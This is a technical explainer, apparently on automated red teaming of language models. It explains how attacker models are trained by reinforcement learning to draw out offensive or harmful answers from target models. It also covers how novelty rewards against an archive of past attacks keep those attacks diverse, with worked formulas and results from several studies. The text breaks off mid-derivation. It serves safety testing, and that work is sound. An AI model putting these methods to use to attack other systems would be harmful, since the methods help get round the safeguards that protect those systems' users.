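# Novelty Rewards Measured Against a Growing Archive of Past Attacks

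## Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, it means writing prompts that draw out answers the developer does not want, such as abuse, private data or instructions for a crime. People do much of this by hand, which is slow and expensive. Automated red teaming uses a second language model to write the prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set out a three-part scheme that later systems have largely kept. An attacker model writes the prompts, the target model under test answers them, and a judge, which is a classifier or another language model, scores whether each answer is a failure.

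The attacker usually learns by reinforcement learning: it produces attacks, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. An attacker trained this way tends to find a trick that works and repeat it. One remedy adds a bonus for attacks that differ from those in a growing archive of earlier ones. The bonus for a given attack changes as the archive grows, so the attacker has to learn from a shifting reward.

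### One turn of the loop

The attacker receives an instruction and writes a prompt, and the target answers it. The judge scores the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it is offensive. The training program then adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring prompts more likely and low-scoring prompts less likely. The program needs only the target's answers, not access to its internals.

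The attacker's weights determine its policy, which is a probability distribution over the prompts it may write. Each attack is one sample from that distribution. The attack success rate is the share of attacks whose answers the judge scores as failures.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a current version. The attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and the judge marks each attack 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attack's advantage is its mark minus the average mark of its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, each success has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The training update raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every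 advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Tava also retrains the target as the attacker improves, whereas the basic scheme leaves the target unchanged.

Judges vary more than the rest of the loop. Perez and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise offensive replies. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model with a written rubric for each goal. The reward is low for output that contains no readable attack, slightly higher for a readable attack that fails, and high for an attack that succeeds.

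### The basic objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective that Perez and colleagues introduced as follows:

max over π of E[ R(y) − β · D_KL( π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z) ) ], with z ~ D, x ~ π(·|z), y ~ p(·|x)

Here z is the instruction given to the attacker, drawn from a dataset D. The attacker's policy is π, and x is the attack it writes. The target model p gives the answer y, R(y) is the judge's score for that answer, and E is the average over these random draws. The remaining term is a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the reference model π_ref, which is normally a copy of the attacker from before this training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the attacks that the attacker writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows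 as the attacker comes to favour prompts that the reference model would rarely write.

Perez and colleagues weighted the two parts slightly differently, with α on the penalty and 1 − α on the reinforcement learning loss. They added the penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. Hong and colleagues use the penalty to keep the attacks close to natural language, since gibberish may score well without resembling anything a user would type.

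### Why the policy narrows

The judge's score does not measure variety. Suppose prompts A and B always succeed, and everything else the attacker might write, C, always fails. A policy that writes only A has an average score of 1, as does a policy that writes only B or one that splits evenly between them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for any task with a right-or-wrong reward, the average score does not depend on how a policy divides its outputs among the correct answers. The learning process therefore determines which of these policies the attacker ends up with, and it favours whichever successful prompt the attacker already writes more often.

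The reason is that an attack influences the update only when the attacker writes it, so the push it receives is proportional to its own probability. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule for a simplified policy that chooses directly from a list of outcomes:

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A·a_A − p_B·a_B

The p's are the probabilities of A and B, and the a's are their advantages, defined here as the reward minus the current average reward. Since A and B receive the same reward, their advantages are equal, and the right-hand side becomes a·(p_A − p_B). This is positive whenever A is more probable than B and some attacks still fail.

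If training starts with 11% for A, 9% for B and 80% for C, A leads B by 1.22 to 1. Under the rule without sampling noise, that lead grows to 1.37 to 1 when half of all attacks succeed, 1.9 to 1 at a success rate of 90%, and 3.6 to 1 at 99%, even though A never earns more than B. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove the general result that the ratio between two equally best options strictly increases in favour of the one that started ahead, as long as not all rewards are equal.

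Real training relies on samples, which makes the problem worse. In groups of 16, an attack with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. An attack that isn't sampled is not reinforced, and it loses probability as others gain. Lochab and colleagues show in a small simulation that training collapses even when all attacks start out equally likely, because chance differences in the early samples lead one attack to dominate. A real attacker spreads each kind of attack over thousands of wordings that share the same weights, so these calculations apply only roughly to kinds of attack.

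The penalty for drift works against collapse. With it, the best possible policy gives each attack a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that complete collapse is never optimal, because every option the reference model can produce keeps some probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two attacks with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so a kind of attack that started out rare stays rare relative to equally rewarded ones. Where rewards differ, the ratio grows exponentially with the difference. If A scores 0.1 more than B and the reference model writes both equally often, the best policy writes A 2.7 times as often when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01. Both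 conclusions are correct, but in the second case a tester who draws a few thousand attacks will probably never see B.

Raising β also has a drawback, as Hong and colleagues point out, because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at red teaming. Perez and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they lowered the penalty weight from 0.4 to 0.3. This raised the share of offensive replies from 13.9% to 42.3%, but the attacks shared far more of their wording.

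### Why testers want coverage

Developers need varied attacks because they use them to retrain the target, and what the target learns to refuse depends on the attacks it saw. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of instructions for hijacking a car and guidance on laundering money. A model that refuses to give one may still give the other. A thousand rewordings of a single trick can therefore achieve a high attack success rate but leave the retrained model with most of its weaknesses. *Active Attacks* (2025) defines effective red teaming as constructing a dataset for safety training, whose prompts must be diverse as well as harmful.

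The same applies to testing without retraining. If the attacker tries only one kind of prompt, its success rate measures only how well that kind works.

### Measuring similarity and diversity

To discourage repetition, a program must measure how similar two texts are. The simpler way is to count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Tell me a story about a dragon" and "tell me a story about a king" have six two-word runs each and share five of them. The count misses paraphrases such as "Recite some fable featuring dragons", which is much the same request but shares no two-word run with either sentence.

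Embeddings make it possible to compare attacks by meaning. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a separate model computes from a text. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If three attacks have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the similarity is 0.8 between the first and second, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third.

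Researchers commonly use three measures for a whole set of attacks:

- Self-BLEU averages the n-gram overlap between each text and the others in the set, so a higher value means less diversity. It borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that combines the overlap for several values of n. For the two story requests above, 6 of 7 single words and 5 of 6 two-word runs match. Using only those two lengths, the score is the square root of 6/7 × 5/6, or 0.85. Many papers multiply it by 100.
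- Mean cosine distance averages the distance over all pairs. The three vectors have distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so the mean is 0.53. Tava uses this measure, computed separately for each harmful request. Padmakumar and colleagues report the equivalent mean similarity.
- The Vendi score estimates how many distinct items the set effectively contains. Put all the pairwise similarities in a square table, with 1 on the diagonal, and divide by the number of items. Find the table's eigenvalues λ, which here add up to 1 and show how the set's variation divides among independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). For the three vectors the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. Three identical attacks would score 1, and three mutually perpendicular ones would score 3.

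The choice of diversity measure matters because two sets of attacks can have the same mean cosine distance even when one is much more varied. A set of 100 attacks made up of 50 copies each of two prompts with perpendicular embeddings has a mean distance of about 0.5. So does a set of 100 in which every attack is about 0.5 from every other. The Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 20 for the second, which is much closer to how a tester who read the attacks would judge their variety.

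Each of the three is only as good as the text comparison it uses. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers that scored well on traditional diversity metrics had often learned only a small set of tactics, and they built a separate measure of an attack's style.

### The archive and a reward that moves

These measures describe attacks after the attacker has written them. To change what the attacker writes next, the reward has to include the comparison. The training program stores earlier attacks in an archive and compares each new attack with them. It adds a novelty reward to the judge's score, and this bonus rises with the new attack's distance from the archive. In Hong and colleagues' version, called curiosity-driven red teaming, the archive keeps every attack the attacker has written during training.

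A reward function is stationary if the same attack earns the same reward, on average, at every point in training. In the basic objective, the judge score is stationary as long as the target and the judge stay fixed. The target may answer the same prompt differently each time, but the prompt's average score does not change. An attack's advantage falls as the attacker improves, because the average it has to beat rises, but its own average reward stays the same.

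A reward function is nonstationary if it changes during training, so the same attack can earn different amounts at different times. Suppose the novelty reward is the mean cosine distance to the archive, and the archive's only entry is at a distance of 0.4 from a new attack. The attack earns a bonus of 0.4 and joins the archive. If the attacker writes it again, its distance to its own copy is 0, so the bonus is the mean of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter rule that blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered. The paper presents this as turning a stationary problem into a nonstationary one to force the attacker to keep searching.

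Novelty is easy to confuse with diversity and randomness. Novelty is a property of a single attack and depends on what is in the archive at that moment. Diversity is a property of a set of attacks and needs no history. Randomness is a property of the policy and is usually measured by entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many prompts and zero when it always writes the same one.

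Randomness, diversity within a batch, and novelty against the archive can vary independently. An attacker that alternates at random between two very different old prompts has some randomness and a fair mean distance within its batches, but produces nothing new. An attacker that repeats one prompt throughout a batch, then switches to an unfamiliar one for the next, has almost no randomness and no diversity within any batch, but still fills its archive with different attacks. This is why Hong and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a novelty reward. They found that a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model's word choices more random) or an entropy bonus alone increased coverage only minimally, since a policy can stay random while repeating a few attacks it has already found.

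## Turning distance from past attacks into a reward

To compute a novelty reward, the training program embeds the new attack and measures its cosine similarity to every attack in the archive. It reduces these similarities to one number, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to the judge's score.

The embedding model stays fixed during training, so the similarity between any two attacks is constant and an attack's novelty reward changes only when the archive does. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for its embeddings.

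Before comparing attacks, Beutel and colleagues adjust each attack's vector so that their measure of style doesn't depend on the attack's topic. They find the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the attacker's goals in a batch, then subtract the part of each attack's vector that lies along those directions. Suppose the goals differ only along the first axis, and two attacks have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). These look very different, with a similarity of −0.28. Subtracting the part along the first axis turns both into (0, 0.6), which raises their similarity to 1, so they count as one tactic applied to two topics.

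### Four scoring rules

Write s(x, x′) for the cosine similarity between a new attack x and an archived attack x′, and X for an archive of N entries. Four rules for the novelty reward B(x) are in common use:

- Mean similarity: B(x) = −(1/N) · Σ s(x, x′), summed over every x′ in X.
- k nearest neighbours: B(x) = −(1/k) · Σ s(x, x′), summed over the k entries most similar to x.
- Single most similar entry: B(x) = 1 − max s(x, x′), where the maximum is over X.
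- n-gram overlap: B(x) = −(1/4) · Σ BLEU_n(x, X), summed over n = 2, 3, 4 and 5, where BLEU_n measures how many of the attack's n-word runs also occur in the archive.

Some of these rules give negative numbers and one gives positive numbers, but this makes no difference when the program adds the novelty reward to the judge's score. Adding 1 to every attack's reward also raises the average by 1, so the advantages stay the same.

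The choice of rule can change which of two attacks looks more novel. Suppose the archive has four entries. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.9 to one and 0.1 to each of the others, so it is nearly a copy of an old attack. Candidate B has a similarity of 0.4 to all four.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | −0.30 | −0.40 | A |
| Single most similar entry | 0.10 | 0.60 | B |
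| k nearest neighbours, k = 2 | −0.50 | −0.40 | B |
| k nearest neighbours, k = 3 | −0.37 | −0.40 | A |

The mean rule gives the near copy, A, the higher reward because its distance from three entries outweighs its closeness to the one it almost duplicates. The k-nearest-neighbour rule corrects this only if k is small enough. With k = 3, it already averages over most of the archive and produces the same wrong ranking. This can also happen in a large archive. Zhao and colleagues use k = 16, so a single near copy counts for one sixteenth of the average, and the attacker can write several versions of an attack before the full penalty applies.

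The n-gram rule compares wording, so the similarities in the example do not determine its result. It penalises A heavily if A shares most of its wording with the old attack, but A may escape the penalty if it paraphrases that attack in new words. The rule also differs from a mean over the archive, because a run of words counts as a match if it occurs in any entry. Suppose the archive holds "tell me a story about a dragon" and "write a poem about a king", and the attacker writes "tell me a story about a king". Every two-word and three-word run in the new request occurs somewhere in the archive, as do three of its four four-word runs and two of its three five-word runs. If the overlap is calculated separately for each length, the average is 0.85, although neither old request is the same as the new one.

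*RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, uses a variant of the k-nearest-neighbour rule that scores an attack only by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It estimates from this distance how densely stored attacks are packed around the new one. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so an attack in a sparse region scores high. The average of these scores estimates the entropy of the stored attacks, which is highest when they are spread evenly through the embedding space. The nearer neighbours don't affect the score, so with k = 2, candidate A would beat candidate B because A's second neighbour is far away.

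Zhao and colleagues introduced the k-nearest-neighbour reward to red teaming because a mean over a long history barely changes when new entries are added. They compared k = 1, k = 16 and the whole archive in runs with success rates of about 69%. Using the whole archive produced the highest mean cosine distance, 0.411 against 0.391 for k = 16, but this version directly rewards that distance. On a rescaled Vendi score computed from embeddings, k = 16 scored highest at 0.123, compared with 0.117 for the whole archive and 0.113 for k = 1. With three random seeds per version, the difference in Vendi score between k = 16 and the whole archive is smaller than the reported errors.

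A second comparison favours the rule more clearly. When Zhao and colleagues put the 16-neighbour reward into the curiosity-driven method, the Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102. Success rates were close, at 44% before and 48% after, although the two runs also weighted the judge's score slightly differently.

### A sum or a mean?

The formula that Hong and colleagues print for their embedding reward has no division by N. It reads as a sum over every attack generated so far:

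B(x) = −Σ φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖² ‖φ(x′)‖²)

The squares in the denominator look like a second slip, but they make no difference for vectors of length 1. The missing division does.

Summing the similarities instead of averaging them would overwhelm the judge's score. In the instruction-following experiments, the attacker wrote 40,000 attacks. If a new attack had an average similarity of 0.3 to all of them, the mean rule would give −0.3 and the sum would give −12,000, while the attack could earn at most 1 by succeeding. Two attacks whose average similarities differed by only 0.01 would be 400 points apart. Even after the first 100 attacks, that difference would equal the full range of the judge's score. Because the sum grows with the archive, no fixed weight could keep the two in balance.

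The appendix suggests that the embedding term is a mean over the archive rather than a sum. Hong and colleagues report that a weight of 1.0 worked best for both novelty terms, which they suggest is because the terms have the same range, 0 to 1, as the judge's score. Only a mean would have a range of that size, because a sum grows with the archive. They also use a reward clipping range of 10. If the embedding term were a sum, an attack with an average similarity of 0.3 would pass that limit once the archive held a few dozen entries. After that, nearly every attack would receive the same clipped reward, whether it succeeded or not.

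Later researchers have treated the term as an average. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an average cosine similarity. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, reprint the sum but call it an average, and their penalty works only with an average. For a similarity s, the penalty is exp(ks) − 1, with k = ln(11/6), which gives 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1. With 1,000 stored attacks at an average similarity of 0.3, a sum would make s 300 and the penalty about 10^79.

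The n-gram term has a smaller version of the same ambiguity. Hong and colleagues describe the term as an average over values of n, but their formula is a sum. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) writes out the average, dividing by five for runs of one to five words. Using a sum instead of an average would multiply the term by the number of lengths, usually four or five, but a smaller weight could offset the increase.

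### Weighing novelty against success

The full reward in curiosity-driven red teaming adds an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the basic objective:

R(y) − β · log(π(x|z)/π_ref(x|z)) − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_1 · B_ngram(x) + λ_2 · B_cos(x)

The entropy bonus, weighted by λ_E, is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. The last two parts are the n-gram and embedding novelty rewards. Hong and colleagues set β to 0.001, λ_E to 0.01, and both novelty weights to 1. In the instruction-following tasks, they added a penalty for gibberish.

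These weights give novelty a lot of influence. Leaving aside the two small terms, an exact copy of an old attack that always succeeds and has an average similarity of 0.3 to the archive scores −0.3: it earns 1 for success, loses 1 for complete n-gram overlap, and loses another 0.3 for similarity. A failed attack that shares no wording with the archive and has an average similarity of 0.2 scores −0.2, which is higher than the repeated success. This discourages the attacker from repeating past attacks, but it also lets the attacker gain reward from unusual prompts that do not work.

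Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning to stop novelty from dominating, and that the best values may depend on the model or task. They still used the same weights in all their experiments. Raising the weight on the entropy bonus to 1 considerably reduced the share of successful attacks.

Beutel and colleagues instead multiply the success score by a novelty score, and by further factors for length and for similarity to an example attack where these apply. An attack with a success score of 0.01 can receive a reward of at most 0.01, however novel it is. They found multiplication the most effective way to stop the attacker from giving up on one of its objectives. However, a factor close to zero obscures the information in the others, so they adjusted the factors to avoid this.

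Multiplication also makes the scale of the novelty score important. An attack's closest match tends to be closer in a long history than in a short one, so raw scores from histories of different lengths are hard to compare. Beutel and colleagues subtract the batch average from each attack's score, divide by the batch's standard deviation plus 0.1, and pass the result through a steep S-shaped function that returns a value between 0 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an attack of average novelty gets 0.5, one 0.1 above average gets 0.92, and one 0.1 below gets 0.08. An attack's novelty reward can therefore change with the other attacks in its batch, even if its own history stays the same.

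### What enters the archive

Like curiosity-driven red teaming, *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* compares each new prompt with every earlier one, including failed ones. Such archives become large. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker wrote 256 attacks in each of 2,000 steps, or 512,000 in total.

Tan and colleagues store only successful attacks in what they call the Attack Success Pool. Their attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past the target. When a rewrite succeeds, the program compares it with the pool and subtracts a penalty for similarity from the reward. After 3,200 training steps, the largest attacker's success rate against the model Qwen3-8B had risen from 22% to 68%. The system also trains the target and the judge, so this increase does not isolate the effect of the pool.

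The two kinds of archive have opposite weaknesses. An archive that holds only successes never records attacks from a region where every attack fails. Suppose the target always refuses a certain kind of prompt, and the nearest stored success has a similarity of 0.3 to it. Under the single-most-similar rule, the attacker earns a novelty reward of 0.7 the first time it writes such a prompt and the same 0.7 the thousandth time, because the failed attempts were never stored.

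If the archive stores failed attacks as well as successful ones, the program penalises attacks that are close to a near miss. Suppose an attack receives a judge's score of 0.45, and a small change to its wording would raise the score to 0.9. The reworded version has a similarity of 0.95 to the failed attempt, so its novelty reward is only 0.05. If the archive held only successes, and the nearest had a similarity of 0.3, the novelty reward would be 0.7. Storing the failure therefore lowers the novelty reward by 0.65, which is more than the 0.45 increase in the judge's score, so the attacker has an incentive to move on just before it finds something that works.

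Multiplying novelty by success largely removes the reward for novel failures, which makes an archive of successes safer to use. It does not help a reworded near miss, whose novelty factor stays low if the archive includes the failed attempt.

Other systems keep a shorter record of past attacks, or none. Beutel and colleagues compare an attack only with earlier attempts in the same short sequence. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) compares it with the other attacks in the group the attacker just wrote for the same request, leaving out any that have lost the request's intent. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, also compares attacks within such a group. One of its rewards favours strategies that are rare in the group, and the other favours attacks that are far from the rest in embedding space after their shared intent has been removed.

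Comparing attacks only within one group requires no archive, and it never lowers an attack's reward because the attacker wrote the same attack long ago. Without an archive, it also cannot stop the attacker from producing the same varied group at every update. Hong and colleagues suggest that this happened to one of their baselines, which rewarded variety in the target's answers within the current batch. Over the whole of training, that baseline drew less varied answers from the target than the curiosity-driven method, which did not directly reward varied answers.

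### The curiosity-driven red-teaming experiments

Hong and colleagues presented their method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. The attacker in all their experiments was the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters. The main benchmarks covered two tasks, each with three random seeds.

In text continuation, the attacker received the first four words of a film review and added up to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). The target, a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, continued the text, and a hate-speech classifier scored the continuation. The attacker wrote 100,000 attacks.

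In the instruction-following task, the attacker received three ordinary instructions and generated a fourth, up to 20 tokens long. The targets were a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions and Dolly-v2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The first of the four baselines was plain reinforcement learning with the basic objective. The second, a 2023 method by Casper and colleagues, added the reward for varied answers. The other two prompted the attacker without reinforcement learning, one with instructions alone and the other with examples of earlier attacks.

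In text continuation, the curiosity-driven attacker drew out toxic answers about as often as the other trained attackers, and its successful attacks were more varied in wording and meaning. In instruction following, it also succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues suspect that successful attacks are harder to find in this task and that exploration therefore helps the attacker find them. The method reportedly drew 196 toxic answers from Llama 2's chat model, although many look harmless.

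In a further experiment, each attacker wrote 120,000 attacks against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The curiosity-driven attacker found about 50,000 distinct prompts whose answers scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while Hong and colleagues report around 500 for the baselines. Four runs of plain reinforcement learning against the GPT-3.5 model found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts, so the baseline depended heavily on the random seed. Prompts that differ by a single character count as distinct, so the 50,000 may represent far fewer kinds of attack.

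The diversity measures also favour the method, because Hong and colleagues score n-gram overlap and embedding distance, the same kinds of quantity their attacker is rewarded for changing. They measure both over all the attacks written during training, so an attacker that repeats one trick for a while and then moves to another can score well even if the final model writes only one kind of attack. This may not matter to a tester who wants a collection of attacks, since the collection includes everything found along the way, but it matters to anyone who plans to reuse the trained attacker.

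### Randomness compared with memory

Hong and colleagues also tested each part of the reward separately in the text-continuation task. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the success rate and the variety of meanings, but had no effect on the variety of wording. Each of the two novelty rewards increased diversity. The n-gram reward increased the variety of meanings as well as wording, even though it compares only words. Combining all three gave the greatest diversity, with a success rate similar to the other versions.

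Simpler ways to get variety worked less well. Plain reinforcement learning at a sampling temperature of 2.0 still produced far less diverse attacks than the curiosity-driven attacker did at 0.7, and no weight on the drift penalty matched the curiosity-driven method on both success and diversity.

Hong and colleagues conclude that methods with a memory outperform methods without one, but their ablation supports only the narrower claim that rewarding dissimilarity from earlier attacks works better than rewarding randomness. It does not show how much memory the attacker needs, because every version with a novelty reward used the full archive. The baseline that used only the current batch does not settle this either, because it rewarded variety in answers, while the curiosity-driven method rewards variety in prompts.

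Beutel and colleagues tested the method on a harder target later in 2024. They used an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and compared each attack only with those from the last 10 batches. Over three runs, the curiosity-driven attacker had an average diversity of 0.08 and a success rate of 69%, with a spread of 42 percentage points. Plain reinforcement learning had a diversity of 0.02 and a success rate of 96%. Their own attacker, without the step that removes topics, reached 0.15 and 86%. The novelty reward still increased variety, but much less reliably than in the original experiments, and they found that the attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The shortened archive may explain part of the difference, since it let the attacker repeat older attacks without a penalty.

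The narrowing that these rewards try to prevent also occurs in much larger attackers. Tava trained a model about 100 times the size of Hong and colleagues' attacker, rewarding it only for success. After 24 updates, the mean cosine distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value in all three runs, while the median success rate in training had risen from 4% to 40%. In two of the runs, the distance first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting value. The experiment confirms the problem in a more recent model, but Tava did not test whether a novelty reward would prevent it.

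Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from the untrained model Qwen3-8B were, on average, slightly more diverse than those from their best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse successful attacks.

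## How the reward changes as the archive grows

Every attack that joins the archive can change the novelty reward for any attack written next. Reward drift is the change in the reward for an attack with fixed wording as other entries arrive. Under the mean rule, each new entry has less effect as the archive grows, and it can raise or lower the reward. Under the k-nearest-neighbour rule, a single entry can have as much effect late in training as early on, but it can only lower the reward.

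### Drift from a single new entry

Suppose the archive has t entries and the fixed attack has an average similarity of m to them, so its reward under the mean rule is −m. A new entry arrives with a similarity of s to the attack. The new average is (t·m + s)/(t + 1), and the reward changes by

ΔB = (m − s)/(t + 1)

The reward falls if the new entry is more similar to the attack than the average entry is, and rises if it is less similar. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the new entry's similarity differs from the average by at most 2, and adding one entry to an archive of t attacks changes the reward by at most 2/(t + 1). That is about 0.002 for an archive of 1,000 attacks, and about 0.000004 for the 512,000 attacks of a full DiveR-CT run.

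Many small changes in the average can still add up to a large one, but the number of attacks the attacker must write grows in proportion to the archive. Moving the average by a given amount takes ten times as many new attacks when the archive is ten times as large.

Under the k-nearest-neighbour rule, let s_k be the similarity of the least similar of the k neighbours. If the new entry's similarity is no higher than s_k, the reward stays the same. If it is higher, the new entry replaces that neighbour, and the reward changes by

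ΔB = −(s − s_k)/k

In an append-only archive, from which the program never removes anything, a fixed attack's reward can only fall or stay level as entries are added. One entry can lower it by up to 2/k, which is 0.125 for k = 16, regardless of the archive's size. The reward starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below −1, so it can fall by at most 2 over the whole of training.

### One attack, repeated

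Suppose the archive has 1,000 entries and the attacker finds an attack with a similarity of 0.2 to each entry. The attacker then writes the same attack repeatedly, and each copy is added to the archive. The table gives the similarity that determines the reward for the next copy.

| Copies in the archive | Mean of all entries | k = 16 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.25 | 1 |
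| 8 | 0.206 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.213 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.273 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |

The mean similarity over the whole archive rises only from 0.2 to about 0.213 after 16 copies. It reaches 0.6 after 1,000 copies, when they make up half the archive. If the mean covers only the 16 nearest neighbours (k = 16), each copy replaces a neighbour whose similarity is 0.2 with one whose similarity is 1, which lowers the reward by 0.05. The mean similarity then reaches 0.6 after 8 copies and 1 after 16, which puts the reward at its minimum of −1.

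If the attack always succeeds, it earns 1 from the judge each time. With a novelty weight of 1, it also earns a novelty reward of 0.8 the first time under either rule. The seventeenth time, the novelty reward is 0.787 under the mean rule and 0 under the 16-neighbour rule.

The mean rule responds even more slowly to repetition when the archive is longer. In the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues, an archive of every attack would have 256,000 entries halfway through training. If the attacker then found a successful attack with an average similarity of 0.2 to the archive and repeated only that attack until training ended, its average similarity would not reach 0.6 until the last step.

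Under the mean rule, an attacker that abandons a trick can earn a higher reward when it later returns to it. After the 1,000 repeats in the table, the archive has 2,000 entries. Suppose the attacker then writes 2,000 attacks that have a similarity of 0 to the repeated attack. The repeated attack's average similarity to the archive falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so its reward rises from −0.6 to −0.3, even though all 1,000 copies are still in the archive. Under the k-nearest-neighbour rule, its reward stays at −1.

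In the full curiosity-driven method, exact copies also lose the n-gram reward, and Zhao and colleagues note that this reward does not weaken as the archive grows. The weakness of the mean rule therefore matters most for paraphrases.

### The analysis behind DiveR-CT

Zhao and colleagues set out the problem mathematically in an appendix by comparing the rewards of two consecutive attacks, the second almost identical to the first. They expect such near-identical attacks to be common because a training update may change the attacker's policy only slightly.

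For the mean rule, they make two assumptions about an attack x_t and its successor x_{t+1}. The similarity between the two is 1 − ε, where ε is small, and both have about the same similarity to each older entry. If m is the average similarity of x_t to the archive, the second attack's reward differs from the first's by about −(1 − ε − m)/(t + 1). This is the drift formula above with s = 1 − ε. Since m lies between −1 and 1, the difference Δ satisfies

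(ε − 2)/(t + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ ε/(t + 1)

Both limits approach zero as t grows. Zhao and colleagues point out that this has a harmful consequence. If an attack earns a high reward because it is unlike all earlier attacks, its near copies earn almost the same reward, so the attacker has an incentive to keep writing them.

The result depends on the second assumption. If a reworded attack's average similarity to the older entries is 0.05 lower than the original's, its reward is about 0.05 higher, however large the archive is. In a long run, the mean rule still gives different rewards to attacks in different parts of the embedding space, but it gives an attack almost the same reward on its hundredth appearance as on its first.

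For the k-nearest-neighbour rule, the analysis makes three assumptions:

1. The next k attacks are all nearly identical to x_t, with similarities of 1 − ε_1, 1 − ε_2 and so on.
2. Each of them has about the same similarity to the old neighbours of x_t as x_t itself does.
3. Each of them is much closer to x_t than the farthest of its k old neighbours is.

When the program scores the first repeat, x_t is already in the archive. By the third assumption, x_t replaces the farthest old neighbour, so the repeat's reward is an average over k − 1 old neighbours and one near copy. Each further repeat has one more near copy among its neighbours, and the k-th has no old neighbours left. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reward is then at most −1 + ε, where −1 is the minimum reward and ε, the largest of the ε_j, is small.

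The last step of this proof sketch needs a small correction, which does not affect the conclusion. The first assumption limits how far each repeat is from x_t, but the final reward also depends on how far the repeats are from one another. Two attacks that each have a similarity of 1 − ε to x_t can have a similarity as low as about 1 − 4ε to each other. For ε = 0.01, the upper bound on the reward is therefore about −0.96 rather than −0.99.

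The result holds even when the repeats are not consecutive, which makes it stronger in one respect than the sketch suggests. In an append-only archive, a near copy remains one of the k neighbours until a closer entry replaces it, so the attacker does not get its reward back by writing other attacks between the repeats.

In another respect the sketch is more favourable than real training, because it adds attacks to the archive one at a time. Attackers usually write attacks in batches, here of 256. If a program scores a whole batch before archiving any of it, an attacker could fill the batch with copies of one new attack and earn the full novelty reward for every copy, since the penalty would begin only with the next batch.

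### Why a nearly stationary reward fails

Changes in the reward as the archive grows discourage repetition, although learning is usually easier when the reward stays the same. Hong and colleagues intended an attack's novelty to decline as the attacker repeated it, pushing the attacker towards prompts it had not yet tried. Under the mean rule, this decline becomes too small to matter once the archive is large. The reward becomes nearly stationary while the attacker is still repeating itself, a state called stagnation.

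The geometry of the mean rule shows what the attacker learns to do in this state. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let μ be the average of the archive's vectors. The average similarity between an attack and the archive is then the dot product of the attack's vector with μ:

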